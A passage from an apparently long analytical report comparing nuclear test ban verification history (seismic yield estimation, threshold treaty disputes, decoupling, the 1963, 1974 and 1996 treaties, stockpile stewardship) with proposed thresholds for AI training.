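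Supporters also assume that governments will adopt thresholds more readily than bans, but so far there is little evidence of this for AI. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, but VandeHei and Allen found that no new laws had passed in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic. If Congress will not pass even a 60-day wait, the claim that thresholds, unlike bans, are attainable is much weaker.

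## Is a limit above zero easier to verify than a ban at zero?

The record of nuclear testing only partly supports the claim that a threshold is easier to verify than a ban at zero. Foreign seismologists could easily detect Soviet tests near the 150-kiloton limit but struggled to measure their size, and for most of the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the limit, probably wrongly. The comprehensive ban avoids disputes about size, but governments still argue over whether a faint tremor was a nuclear test.

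### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

A state checking on a test ban has to detect a tremor and work out what caused it. If the treaty allows tests up to some size, the state also has to estimate the yield.

Explosions and earthquakes shake the ground differently. A buried explosion pushes outward on the rock about equally in every direction, so it produces mainly compression waves, which move rock back and forth along the wave's path. An earthquake happens when two blocks of the earth's crust slip past each other, and most of its energy goes into shear waves, which move rock from side to side. Earthquakes also produce stronger waves along the earth's surface. If an event's surface waves are strong relative to its compression waves, seismologists conclude that it was probably an earthquake.

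The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, found that location and depth alone were enough to classify more than 90 per cent of seismic events in the Soviet Union as earthquakes. The deepest nuclear explosions had been about 2.5 kilometres down, so a tremor that starts below 15 kilometres is almost certainly natural.

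Small events are harder to identify, partly because their surface waves may be too weak to record. Quarry blasts are a particular problem because a chemical explosion pushes on the rock in much the same way as a nuclear one. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, found that blasting would not overwhelm a system for monitoring a full ban, contrary to what some experts had feared in the early 1990s. Mining companies usually set off a large blast as many small charges separated by short delays, which shakes the ground much less than a single buried charge would. Seismologists were detecting only about a hundredth as many blasts as people had expected from the amount of explosive in use.

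### The disputes of 1960 and 1963

These difficulties shaped the first attempts at a test ban. In February 1960 President Eisenhower proposed to ban underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75 and exempt smaller ones until research had improved ways to identify them. The Soviet Union would accept the threshold if all sides also stopped the smaller tests during the research. The two positions were fairly close by the spring, but relations collapsed in May, after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

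Eisenhower's limit was a magnitude, which seismologists can read from their instruments, so it seemed to avoid arguments about yield. But it would have allowed the United States to test bombs about four times as powerful as those the Soviet Union could test. According to formulas that seismologists published decades later, a magnitude of 4.75 corresponds to about 10.6 kilotons at the American test site in Nevada but only 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

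Nobody could have known this in 1960, because the Soviet Union had not yet tested a nuclear weapon underground, but Soviet delegates hinted at it. They reported that 660 tons of chemical explosive set off in Kyrgyzstan had produced as strong a signal as a five-kiloton nuclear explosion would in Nevada. Albert Latter, an American physicist who had co-written the original paper on muffling nuclear tests, refused to accept this claim without supporting details. Khalturin and colleagues consider the Soviet report understandable given what seismologists now know about the two sites.

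By early 1963 the negotiators were discussing a full ban and disagreed about how many inspections to allow. The Soviet Union offered three a year on its territory, while the United States had lowered its demand to seven. Inspectors would have visited the sites of tremors that seismologists could not explain. A formula in the Office of Technology Assessment study implies that about 500 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more occur in and around the Soviet Union in a typical year, roughly 170 of them outside the ocean areas where a secret test would be implausible. (In Nevada, magnitude 4 corresponds to a test of a little over a kiloton.) Depth and wave patterns would identify most of the 170 as earthquakes, but probably not all.

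Suppose 20 unexplained events remained and one of them was a nuclear test. If inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would have a 15 per cent chance of including the test site, and seven would have a 35 per cent chance. Real inspectors would do better by going to the most suspicious sites first. A government planning a series of tests would also risk detection with each one. Seven inspections would have been a better deterrent than three, but neither could have guaranteed that the Soviet Union was not testing.

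Ifft, who helped negotiate the later threshold treaty for the United States, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that Kennedy settled for a partial ban because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, resisted on-site inspections. The two governments were four inspections a year apart, which seems a small gap given that both said they wanted a ban. Soviet fear of spying and Kennedy's need for 67 Senate votes probably mattered at least as much as the seismology.

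### How a legal test could look three times too large

The threshold treaty of 1974 should have been easier to verify than a ban at zero, because no one can hide a 150-kiloton explosion. But the negotiators did not base the limit on what their instruments could measure. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon arrived in Moscow proposing 100. The limit rose to 150 because the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, would not accept less. Foreign stations could have monitored any of the three levels, and the highest interfered least with American weapons work.

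To estimate an explosion's yield, seismologists first measure the height of its compression waves on a recording. They divide that height by the duration of one wave cycle, take the logarithm, and add a correction for the distance between the explosion and the station. The result is the magnitude, and each additional unit means waves ten times as large. Seismologists then convert the magnitude into yield with a formula based on past explosions whose yields they know.

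The US government's formula was poorly suited to Soviet tests because it came mostly from American tests in Nevada. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps even partly molten, and absorbs much of an explosion's energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid and transmits seismic waves well, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there than in Nevada.

The constants that the US government used are classified, but Khalturin and colleagues give two published formulas for explosions in hard rock. In both, m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and the logarithm is to base 10:

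- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

The treaty allowed Soviet tests of up to 150 kilotons. The logarithm of 150 is about 2.18, so the Semipalatinsk formula gives a test of exactly that size a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or 6.08. An analyst who wrongly used the Nevada formula would subtract 3.92 from 6.08 and divide by 0.81, which gives 2.67. That is the logarithm of 467, so the legal test would appear to be more than three times the limit.

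With the Nevada formula, the Soviet Union would have had to keep its tests below about 44 kilotons for them to look legal.

American officials had reason to expect this problem. In 1965 the United States had exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island, where the rock also transmits waves well, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. Yet when the two countries began observing the threshold in 1976, the Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests reported Soviet yields well over the limit. The Carter administration complained privately to Moscow, which rejected the charge.

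In 1977 the centre's scientific advisers agreed unanimously that it needed a correction for the difference between the sites. They chose one about half as large as the data suggested, according to van der Vink and Paine, because they wanted to be sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. The published formulas give an idea of how much this mattered:

| How an analyst converts a magnitude of 6.08 | Estimated yield |
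| --- | --- |
| Semipalatinsk formula | 150 kilotons |
| Nevada formula with half the site correction | about 265 kilotons |
| Nevada formula with no correction | about 467 kilotons |

A cautious correction like this reduces the chance of missing a real violation but leads to more false accusations. From 1981 until 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

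### What a margin of error allows

Even with the right formula, individual estimates vary. In the 1980s American officials described their method as accurate to within a factor of two. This meant that if the Soviet Union exploded many devices of exactly 150 kilotons, 95 per cent of the estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

Defense Department witnesses told Congress that tests of 300 to 450 kilotons would be militarily useful, because most Soviet intercontinental missiles by then carried warheads of around 500 kilotons. This was a serious reason to worry about violations. But their claim that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300 was misleading. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of registering as 150 or less. For two such tests in a row, the chance was about 1 in 1,600. The error was also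 just as likely to make a 300-kiloton test look like 600.

Smaller violations were another matter. With the same margin of error, a 200-kiloton test had roughly one chance in five of registering as legal.

Random error can also make a country that complies with a limit appear to violate it. If a country conducted 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, there was a 92 per cent chance that at least one would be measured at 225 kilotons or more. The congressional study found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have central estimates above the limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed it. The study concluded that the Soviet results were what one would expect from a country obeying the treaty.

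The negotiators had foreseen some of this. Weapon designers cannot predict yields exactly either, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. This allowance was sensible, but it made the limit vaguer and let a government that wanted to cheat a little call the breach an accident.

Van der Vink directed the congressional study, so his later article does not independently confirm it. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site to show that monitoring could work. Their claim that officials misused the uncertainty to hold off a full test ban deserves more caution than their account of the seismology, which other sources support. British seismologists corrected more fully for the geology and got lower yield estimates, and Ifft writes that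 experts eventually accepted these as more accurate. He adds that, to his knowledge, it is still unclear whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit.

### Measuring yield at the test site

The best way to correct a wrong formula is to calibrate it by recording the signal from an explosion of known yield at the same site. The 1974 treaty required each side to give the other the yields of two past tests from each geologically distinct part of its test sites, but only after ratification. The Senate delayed ratification, partly because senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields, so the data that would have eased those doubts remained unavailable.

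It was reasonable to object to relying on these data, because the treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields that the other reported. The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet tests itself, using a hydrodynamic method, which tracks the shock wave through the rock close to the explosion. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a second hole, drilled about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface record how quickly it shortens. A more powerful explosion produces a faster shock wave.

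The administration said this method, which it called CORRTEX, was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. But van der Vink and Paine report that, for a test near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the crushing point would change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The congressional study concluded that seismic methods could be about as accurate once the sites had been calibrated.

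The two governments tried the hydrodynamic method together in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada on 17 August, and an American team measured a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. CORRTEX put the yield of the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that Soviet seismologists had estimated 140 kilotons, which was under the limit, using the distant stations that American officials considered unreliable. American officials insisted that the test had been below the threshold, and they were probably right. But they were now asking others to allow for measurement error, which their own government had often refused to do for Soviet tests.

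Ifft says both sides came away satisfied and more confident that they could verify the treaty. The Senate approved it unanimously in September 1990, and it entered into force that December. Under the new terms, each country could measure yields at the other's site for tests planned above 50 kilotons and send inspectors for those above 35, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). The Soviet Union used its rights at two American tests, but the United States never used its own because Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing the next year.

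It is hard to say how much of the delay was really about verification. A former Pentagon official quoted by van der Vink and Paine said some colleagues liked CORRTEX because it was useless for monitoring a full ban. CORRTEX requires a hole beside the bomb, so it works only when the testing country announces the test and invites observers. Perfecting it took time away from work on a comprehensive treaty. Still, the experiment ended most of the dispute, which suggests that access to the test sites would have helped much earlier.

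### What a ban at zero can miss

Under a comprehensive ban, an analyst who mistakes a 150-kiloton test for a 467-kiloton one has still identified a violation. Verification is instead hardest for the smallest explosions.

The 1996 treaty relies on the International Monitoring System, a network of more than 300 planned stations and laboratories worldwide. Seismometers record tremors, underwater microphones monitor the oceans, low-frequency sound detectors monitor the atmosphere, and air samplers check for radioactive particles and gases. The designers aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton, but the network has detected smaller ones in some places. In 2006, while still under construction, it detected North Korea's first test, which had a yield below a kiloton. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, says the network is more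 effective than the treaty's negotiators expected.

The smallest test that seismologists can detect depends heavily on the rock, the distance to the nearest stations and the background noise. Under good conditions, they can detect very small tests. In 1985 an array of instruments in Norway clearly recorded a Soviet explosion of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away. Ringdal (1989) estimated that Norwegian instruments could detect tests of 0.1 kilotons or less at Semipalatinsk.

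Those figures are for bombs packed tightly into rock. A government trying to hide a test could explode the device in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. The pressure spreads over a much larger wall, and if the cavity is big enough, the rock springs back instead of cracking and flowing. In 1966 American scientists tried this with a 0.38-kiloton device in a salt cavity left by an earlier 5.3-kiloton explosion. The low-frequency waves were about 70 times smaller than they would have been from an ordinary test.

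Reducing the seismic waves by a factor of 70 lowers the magnitude by about 1.85. By the Semipalatinsk formula, a five-kiloton test would normally have a magnitude of 4.97. In a large enough cavity, its magnitude would be about 3.1, the same as that of about 17 tons of well-buried explosive, and it could pass for a mining blast.

Building the cavity is a serious obstacle. Fully muffling a five-kiloton explosion in salt would require a cavity with a radius of at least 43 metres. The usual method is to dissolve the salt with water, which would take months or even a year and leave enormous quantities of brine to dispose of. Satellites might detect this work. Decoupling also works less well at high frequencies, where it reduces seismic waves by a factor of perhaps seven to ten, so stations near the site have a better chance of identifying the explosion.

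In 1988 most experts thought that a good network of seismic stations inside the Soviet Union, together with strict rules on large chemical blasts, could monitor a limit of about five kilotons against a determined cheat, though individual estimates ranged from one to ten. Seismologists have better instruments and many more stations today, but muffled tests of a kiloton or less are still hard to monitor.

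These estimates weaken the case for low thresholds too. Under a one-kiloton limit, monitors would still have to search the whole country for muffled tests above the limit. They would also have to measure the legal tests, and yield estimates are less reliable for small explosions, which do not always transmit their energy well to the surrounding rock. A threshold is clearly easier to monitor only if it is high enough that nobody could hide a violation. The Office of Technology Assessment put that level at about ten kilotons and suggested that governments could start there, build a network capable of monitoring one or two kilotons, and lower the limit as they gained confidence in it.

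The comprehensive treaty provides for on-site inspections when monitoring stations leave an event in doubt. Any member could request one, and it would go ahead if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council agreed. Inspectors could look for disturbed ground and sample the soil and air for radioactive gases. But the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force, which has not happened, so the monitoring stations have run provisionally for decades without them.

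### The Lop Nur allegation

A dispute in 2026 exposed this weakness. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* records that early in the year US under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno accused China of conducting decoupled, low-yield nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020. The US government says that test took place at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site in the western desert.

Seismologists recorded an event there that day. But according to the Arms Control Association, the available data from the monitoring system and other civilian networks are inconclusive, and nobody has independently confirmed the American accusation. Seismic data may not be enough to distinguish a nuclear explosion this small from a chemical one or an earthquake.

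The claim that China muffled the test makes the accusation especially hard to check. A decoupled test would produce a weak and ambiguous signal, but so would many harmless events. It is also hard to estimate the yield from the magnitude without knowing whether there was a cavity and how large it was. The US government may have satellite images or intercepted communications that support its conclusion. Without seeing such evidence, outsiders have little reason to be confident that the accusation is true or that it is false.

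On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at the Nevada site. The experiment was meant especially to improve the detection of decoupled, or muffled, explosions (NNSA, 2026). Researchers released tracer chemicals and recorded the blast with seismometers, gas samplers, and acoustic and electromagnetic sensors. The results should help them recognise a muffled test in future and perhaps reinterpret the 2020 recordings, but they are not evidence of what China did. In its announcement, the agency treated the Chinese test as an established fact, but the experiment suggests that the United States still has something to learn about detecting such explosions.

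Visits might do more. In October, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was pushing for the two countries to inspect each other's nuclear sites. Their usefulness in this dispute would depend on where the visitors could go and what they could do. The radioactive gases that best indicate a nuclear explosion decay within days or months, so a team arriving six years later would not find them. Some other products of an explosion last for decades, but they would be underground and visitors would probably have to drill for them, so a tour of the buildings would settle very little.

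An unproven accusation about a small explosion could contribute to the return of much larger ones. President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and Kimball expects that other countries would follow a US test with their own.

### How much, or whether at all

The largest violation that could escape notice is smaller under the ban at zero than it was under the threshold. Under the 1974 treaty, a test 50 kilotons over the limit had a fair chance of passing as legal. Under the comprehensive ban, a government could probably hide at most a few kilotons, and only with a large cavity and a lot of luck. Thresholds are easier to verify in a narrower sense, because a government can be confident without on-site inspections that its rival has not gone far beyond the limit.

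The two kinds of dispute also need different evidence. A dispute about size is about how to convert one measurement into another, and the parties can largely settle it by calibrating their instruments together. A calibration at one site applies to every later test there. If Russia published complete and checkable records of Soviet test yields after 1976, historians could also check whether the old accusations were true. A limit on AI training would raise a similar conversion problem if outsiders had to infer the amount of computation from, say, a data centre's electricity use.

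Investigators need physical evidence from the site, preferably within weeks, to establish whether a test took place, because calibration cannot show this. Radioactive gas from a recent nuclear explosion would be close to proof of a violation under a comprehensive ban, but not under a threshold, which would allow small tests. Finding no gas is much weaker evidence of compliance, because a well-sealed test may not leak. A government that has not tested therefore cannot easily clear itself from a distance, and its best option is to let inspectors in.

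Nobody knows how well such inspections would work in a real dispute, because the treaty that provides for them has never been in force. Experience with the threshold treaty is mildly encouraging, since the accusations faded after each side let the other's scientists onto its test site. But those scientists were measuring announced tests, whereas an inspector at Lop Nur would be looking for a test that China might have tried hard to hide.

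## Did partial test bans lead to a full ban or delay it?

The partial ban of 1963 probably did not prevent a full ban, because the Soviet Union would not accept the inspections that a full ban then required. But it did remove the fallout that had made people campaign against testing, and governments made little effort to negotiate a full ban for the next 14 years. The 150-kiloton limit of 1974 was less clearly a step forward, because arguments over it twice interfered with efforts to reach a full ban. The end of the Cold War contributed more to the full ban treaty of 1996 than either earlier agreement did.

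### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The nuclear powers paused testing before they agreed on any treaty. The Soviet Union finished a large series of tests in early 1958 and announced a halt. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a full ban would open in Geneva. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain hurried through more tests before that date, and the year's total reached 116, a record at the time. None of the three tested in 1959 or 1960.

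The halt was never legally binding. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* (1985), Eisenhower ended the formal moratorium after 1959 and promised only to announce any new tests in advance. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. By 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff were pressing President Kennedy to resume testing. According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), Khrushchev faced similar pressure from the Soviet military. He moved first, during the crisis over West Berlin. Moscow announced its decision to resume testing on 30 August 1961 and carried out 30 atmospheric tests within 60 days, including one of 57 megatons.

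A series of that size takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union almost certainly began preparing while it was still observing the halt. The United States responded with small underground tests within two weeks, but it was not ready for a full atmospheric series until the following spring.

The world's nuclear powers set off 249 explosions in 1961 and 1962, compared with 303 in all the years before. From 1958 to 1962 they averaged about 74 a year, twice the average of the previous three years, even though the period includes the testing moratorium. Testing was already growing quickly, so the moratorium may not have caused the surge, but it seems to have postponed tests more than it prevented them.

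### Test numbers before and after 1963

The table compares the eight years before 1963 with the eight years after, using yearly counts from Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*. The atmospheric figures include a few underwater tests.

| Country | Atmospheric, 1955–62 | Underground, 1955–62 | Atmospheric, 1964–71 | Underground, 1964–71 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 163 | 88 | 0 | 338 |
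| Soviet Union | 201 | 2 | 0 | 133 |
| Britain | 18 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| France | 4 | 2 | 27 | 8 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Total | 386 | 94 | 38 | 483 |

The three parties stopped atmospheric testing completely. France continued until 1974 and China until 1980, but atmospheric tests still fell by 90 per cent. This was a large gain for public health. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 US government study that tentatively linked fallout from 1950s tests to more than 11,000 American deaths.

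The total number of explosions rose slightly, from 480 to 521. American tests increased by about a third, while Soviet tests fell by about a third. The Soviet Union had tested underground only twice before 1963, and underground tests cost more, so the treaty may have slowed its programme for a while. Any such effect had ended by 1978, when the Soviet Union set off 31 nuclear explosions and the United States 19.

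### Did the treaty take away the pressure for a full ban?

Kennedy needed the Joint Chiefs' support to get the treaty through the Senate, and he won it by promising to run an extensive programme of underground tests and maintain strong weapons laboratories. He also promised to stay ready to resume atmospheric testing, a sensible precaution after the Soviet Union resumed it in 1961. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. To secure the partial ban, Kennedy had therefore committed the government to tests that a full ban would have stopped.

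Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, argue that the treaty weakened public pressure by ending the most visible part of the arms race. The National Academies' history makes the same point and finds little serious effort towards a full ban until 1977. This is plausible because parents had a personal reason to object to strontium in their children's teeth, and much less reason to object to an explosion deep under Nevada. The timing does not prove that the treaty caused the delay, though, because diplomats also turned to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and many peace campaigners turned to Vietnam.

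It is also doubtful that continued public pressure would have achieved much. Years of public alarm before 1963 had produced only a moratorium that collapsed. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of three inspections a year, and when the American and British negotiators reached Moscow he ruled out even one. Carl Kaysen, a member of the American team, recalled that the team telephoned Soviet geophysicists they knew, whose expertise a full ban would have required, and nobody answered.

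In the summer of 1963, the realistic alternative to a partial ban was no treaty. If the partial ban delayed a full one, it did so later, by removing the chance that continued fallout would force governments to agree to a full ban in, say, 1970. Holding out for a full ban would have meant several more years of fallout.

### What the 150-kiloton limit stopped

The 1974 threshold treaty came from a political need for a quick agreement. President Nixon was due in Moscow that summer, the main treaty on long-range missiles was not ready, and the Watergate scandal gave him another reason to want a success abroad. A high threshold avoided both the problem of inspections and opposition from the weapons laboratories.

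The Threshold Test Ban Treaty also required little of either side. Timerbaev (2007), who helped negotiate it for the Soviet Union, writes in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that both had largely finished developing their most powerful warheads by the early 1970s. An American official told him ten years later that the US military had wanted a limit of 600 kilotons, Henry Kissinger had cut this to 200, and Nixon then proposed 150 at the summit. This second-hand story conflicts with van der Vink and Paine's account, in which the Pentagon pushed the limit up from 100.

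Still, the limit did stop some work. Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet and 13 American tests above 150 kilotons between 1972 and 1976, though the American figure is approximate because it includes a test from 1971. Soviet weapons officials had hoped to keep an allowance of one or two explosions above a megaton and three or four of 500 kilotons. After 1976 neither country could legally test its largest warheads at full power. But the two countries set off nearly as many nuclear explosions from 1977 to 1981 (215) as from 1971 to 1975 (223).

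Some supporters of a full ban said at the time that a limit of 150 kilotons was so high as to be meaningless. They also predicted that once governments wrote a threshold into a treaty, it would be hard to remove. Defenders of the threshold hoped the parties would lower it in stages to zero, but the parties never did.

### Why the talks of 1977 to 1980 failed

In 1977, President Carter reopened negotiations with the Soviet Union and Britain on a full ban, and they went well at first. Leonard (2017) reports that the three governments had agreed on 90 to 95 per cent of the text by the end of the year. The treaty would have lasted only about three years. The United States and the Soviet Union would each have accepted ten sealed, automatic seismic stations on its territory, whereas in 1963 the Soviet Union had offered three. A government could ask to inspect a suspicious site, but the government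 asked could refuse if it explained why.

The remaining disputes included a surprisingly small one over stations in Britain. The Soviet Union wanted ten there too, but the British government would approve only one. The US secretary of state called the result a "deadlock" in a letter quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Meanwhile, Carter needed senior officers to support his missile treaty in the Senate. Many of them disliked the test ban because they worried about the reliability of ageing warheads, so his administration let the talks slow down. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 then ended any real prospect of agreement.

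A dispute over the threshold treaty somewhat harmed the talks on a full ban. In the autumn of 1980, American officials repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of testing above the treaty's 150-kiloton limit, and the U.S. State Department's historians say this further chilled relations. The accusations were probably wrong, and they came too late to be the main reason the talks failed.

The treaty was an obstacle again in 1986, when Mikhail Gorbachev was pressing for a full ban and the Soviet Union did not test at all. Gorbachev accepted President Reagan's proposal that the two countries first improve verification of the threshold treaty and only then discuss ending tests, step by step. This is the best evidence that a threshold delayed a ban, though Reagan would probably have refused one anyway, because his administration had told Congress in 1983 that it needed tests to develop and modernise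 warheads.

### How earlier agreements prepared the ground

In the preamble to the 1963 treaty, the parties promised to keep trying to end all nuclear weapon tests "for all time", and they repeated the aim in the Non-Proliferation Treaty five years later. The preamble was unenforceable, but states without nuclear weapons cited it at conferences in 1975 and 1980 to criticise the superpowers for failing to negotiate a full ban. In 1991 some of these states tried to amend the 1963 treaty to make it a full ban. The United States and Britain, which could each veto amendments, opposed the attempt.

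Scientists made more practical progress. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, in which seismologists from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries worked out how to pool their recordings. The group kept meeting through the 1980s, when governments were not negotiating a test ban. It ran worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995, which became the basis for the comprehensive treaty's monitoring network. The group's work probably saved the negotiators years. But it was preparing for a full ban from the start, and governments could have set up the group without either of the earlier test treaties.

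The limited treaties did more to get inspectors onto test sites. In 1976 the Soviet Union signed a companion agreement on "peaceful" nuclear explosions, such as those for digging canals, that allowed foreign observers at the largest projects. Only 13 years earlier, Khrushchev had refused to allow even one inspection. The two countries never really used the agreement because they lost interest in such large projects. The joint measurements at their test sites in 1988 went further in practice.

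### What produced the treaty of 1996

The end of the Cold War removed much of the reason for developing new warheads. The Soviet moratorium of 1991 and the American law of 1992 stopped both countries' tests, and President Clinton extended the American halt in 1993. Negotiations opened in Geneva in January 1994.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty then gave the negotiators a deadline. Its original 25-year term ended in 1995, and its members had to decide whether to extend it. States without nuclear weapons could, for once, withhold their agreement if the nuclear powers ignored their promise of a full test ban. The members made the treaty permanent as part of a package of commitments that included finishing a test ban by 1996, according to Lawrence Scheinman of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

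France and China each ran a final series of tests before the full ban was agreed, much as the three earlier powers had done in 1958. China's last test took place on 29 July 1996, eleven days before the negotiations ended. The conference's rules required everyone's consent, and India blocked the treaty because it wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarmament by a fixed date. Australia got around the veto by taking the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

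The treaties of 1963, 1974 and 1996 could have come in the same order even if the earlier ones had made no difference, because the superpowers agreed on limits when relations improved, and relations improved most around 1990. Nobody can know whether fallout would eventually have forced a full ban if the 1963 talks had failed, or whether open-air testing would have continued. Of the 2,058 nuclear explosions up to 2017, 1,446 took place from 1964 to 1996. The partial ban kept the great majority of these underground, which was a gain if a full ban was not achievable in the 1960s, but if one was achievable, settling for less allowed most of them.

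### A treaty not in force and a threat to resume

Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the comprehensive treaty in July 2026, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), a release from the CTBTO, which runs the treaty's monitoring network. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have all ratified it, which gives each of them a veto, and nine have not yet done so. The negotiators chose this rule over requiring a set number of ratifications from any states, partly because some nuclear powers did not want to be bound while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free.

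A simpler rule requiring 60 ratifications would have brought the treaty into force years ago, since 97 states had ratified by early 2003. But the treaty would still not have bound the United States or China, neither of which has ratified it, and inspectors would have had no right to enter either country.

The ban has largely held even without legal force. North Korea is the only country publicly confirmed to have tested since 1998, most recently in September 2017. China and Russia deny the American accusations against them.

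Political support has weakened, however. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position, though it remains a signatory. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that the Russian government blames the United States for keeping the treaty out of force. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy tests nuclear weapons, not the Department of War, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some listeners thought Trump meant nuclear explosions, others thought he meant missile tests, and later statements from his administration did not settle the question.

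The United States had not resumed explosive testing by early December 2026. The specialists interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) thought that if it did, countries following its example would have more to learn from new tests than it would. That is a strong practical argument for US restraint, since the United States has conducted 1,030 tests and China only 45.

If the United States and Russia resumed testing, the older treaties would still require them to test underground and stay at or below 150 kilotons. Each could send inspectors to the other's larger tests, although Ifft doubted that either had the equipment and trained staff ready. China never signed the 1963 treaty, and the 1974 treaty covers only the United States and Russia, so the comprehensive treaty, which China has signed but not ratified, is the only one of the three that restrains China.

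## Stockpile stewardship as the price of a full test ban

The US weapons laboratories accepted an end to nuclear testing in the 1990s partly because the government promised them a large research programme to replace the tests. The programme, stockpile stewardship, maintains nuclear warheads by experiment and simulation, without nuclear explosions. It helped unite the US government behind a full ban, though it did not persuade the Senate. It also kept the country's weapon designers at work, so some critics regard it as a way around the ban.

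### Why the laboratories wanted to keep testing

American nuclear warheads explode in two stages. In the first stage, or primary, chemical explosives crush a hollow shell of plutonium, the pit, until a chain reaction begins. The heat fuses hydrogen gas inside the pit, releasing neutrons that speed up the chain reaction, a step called boosting. The primary then sets off the second stage, which supplies most of the yield in a large weapon. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report*, the second stage fails completely if the primary produces too little energy. A fairly small loss of power in an old primary could therefore ruin the whole weapon.

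The laboratories also argued that American warheads were unusually sensitive to aging, because designers had refined them to get the highest possible yield for their weight. Russian warheads were less refined and might last better without tests.

Checks on the stockpile did find faults. *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (1996), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reports 2,400 findings from these checks. Of these, 370 lowered a weapon's reliability or led to some action, and 118 led to retrofits or major design changes. The Energy Department aimed to check at least 40 weapons of each type every four years. If a fault affected one weapon in ten, a random sample of 40 would have about a 99 per cent chance of including a faulty one. But neither flying a warhead without its plutonium nor taking it apart can directly show whether its primary would still boost.

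Safety was another argument for testing. An accident should not cause a nuclear explosion in an American warhead, but it can scatter plutonium. In 1966 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with its refuelling tanker over Spain, and the chemical explosives in two of the bombs went off on impact with the ground. Sixteen hundred American servicemen spent almost three months cleaning up. The laboratories wanted to put a less sensitive explosive into the warheads on submarine missiles, and that change would have required nuclear tests.

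They also worried about losing staff. Designers had learned their trade by designing and exploding weapons, and without that work the best scientists might leave.

### The bargain of 1993

The 1992 law that halted American testing allowed up to 15 more tests before the final cut-off, if they fixed specific problems. In spring 1993 officials asked the new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, to approve all 15: six for each of the two design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, and three for Britain. O'Leary, a lawyer with no background in nuclear weapons, astonished her staff by asking to hear the arguments first.

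The physicist Frank von Hippel, who attended the meeting that followed, recalls in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019) that the proposals did not fit the law well. The law allowed safety tests only for adding a specific feature to an existing warhead, and the Navy had already rejected the safer explosive because heavier warheads would shorten the range of its missiles. For a reliability test, the president had to certify that it was vital to national security, but the laboratories did not seem to have specific doubts about any weapon.

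Sidney Drell, a physicist and longtime government adviser, supported the tests because he thought the laboratory directors would not otherwise back a test ban treaty in the Senate.

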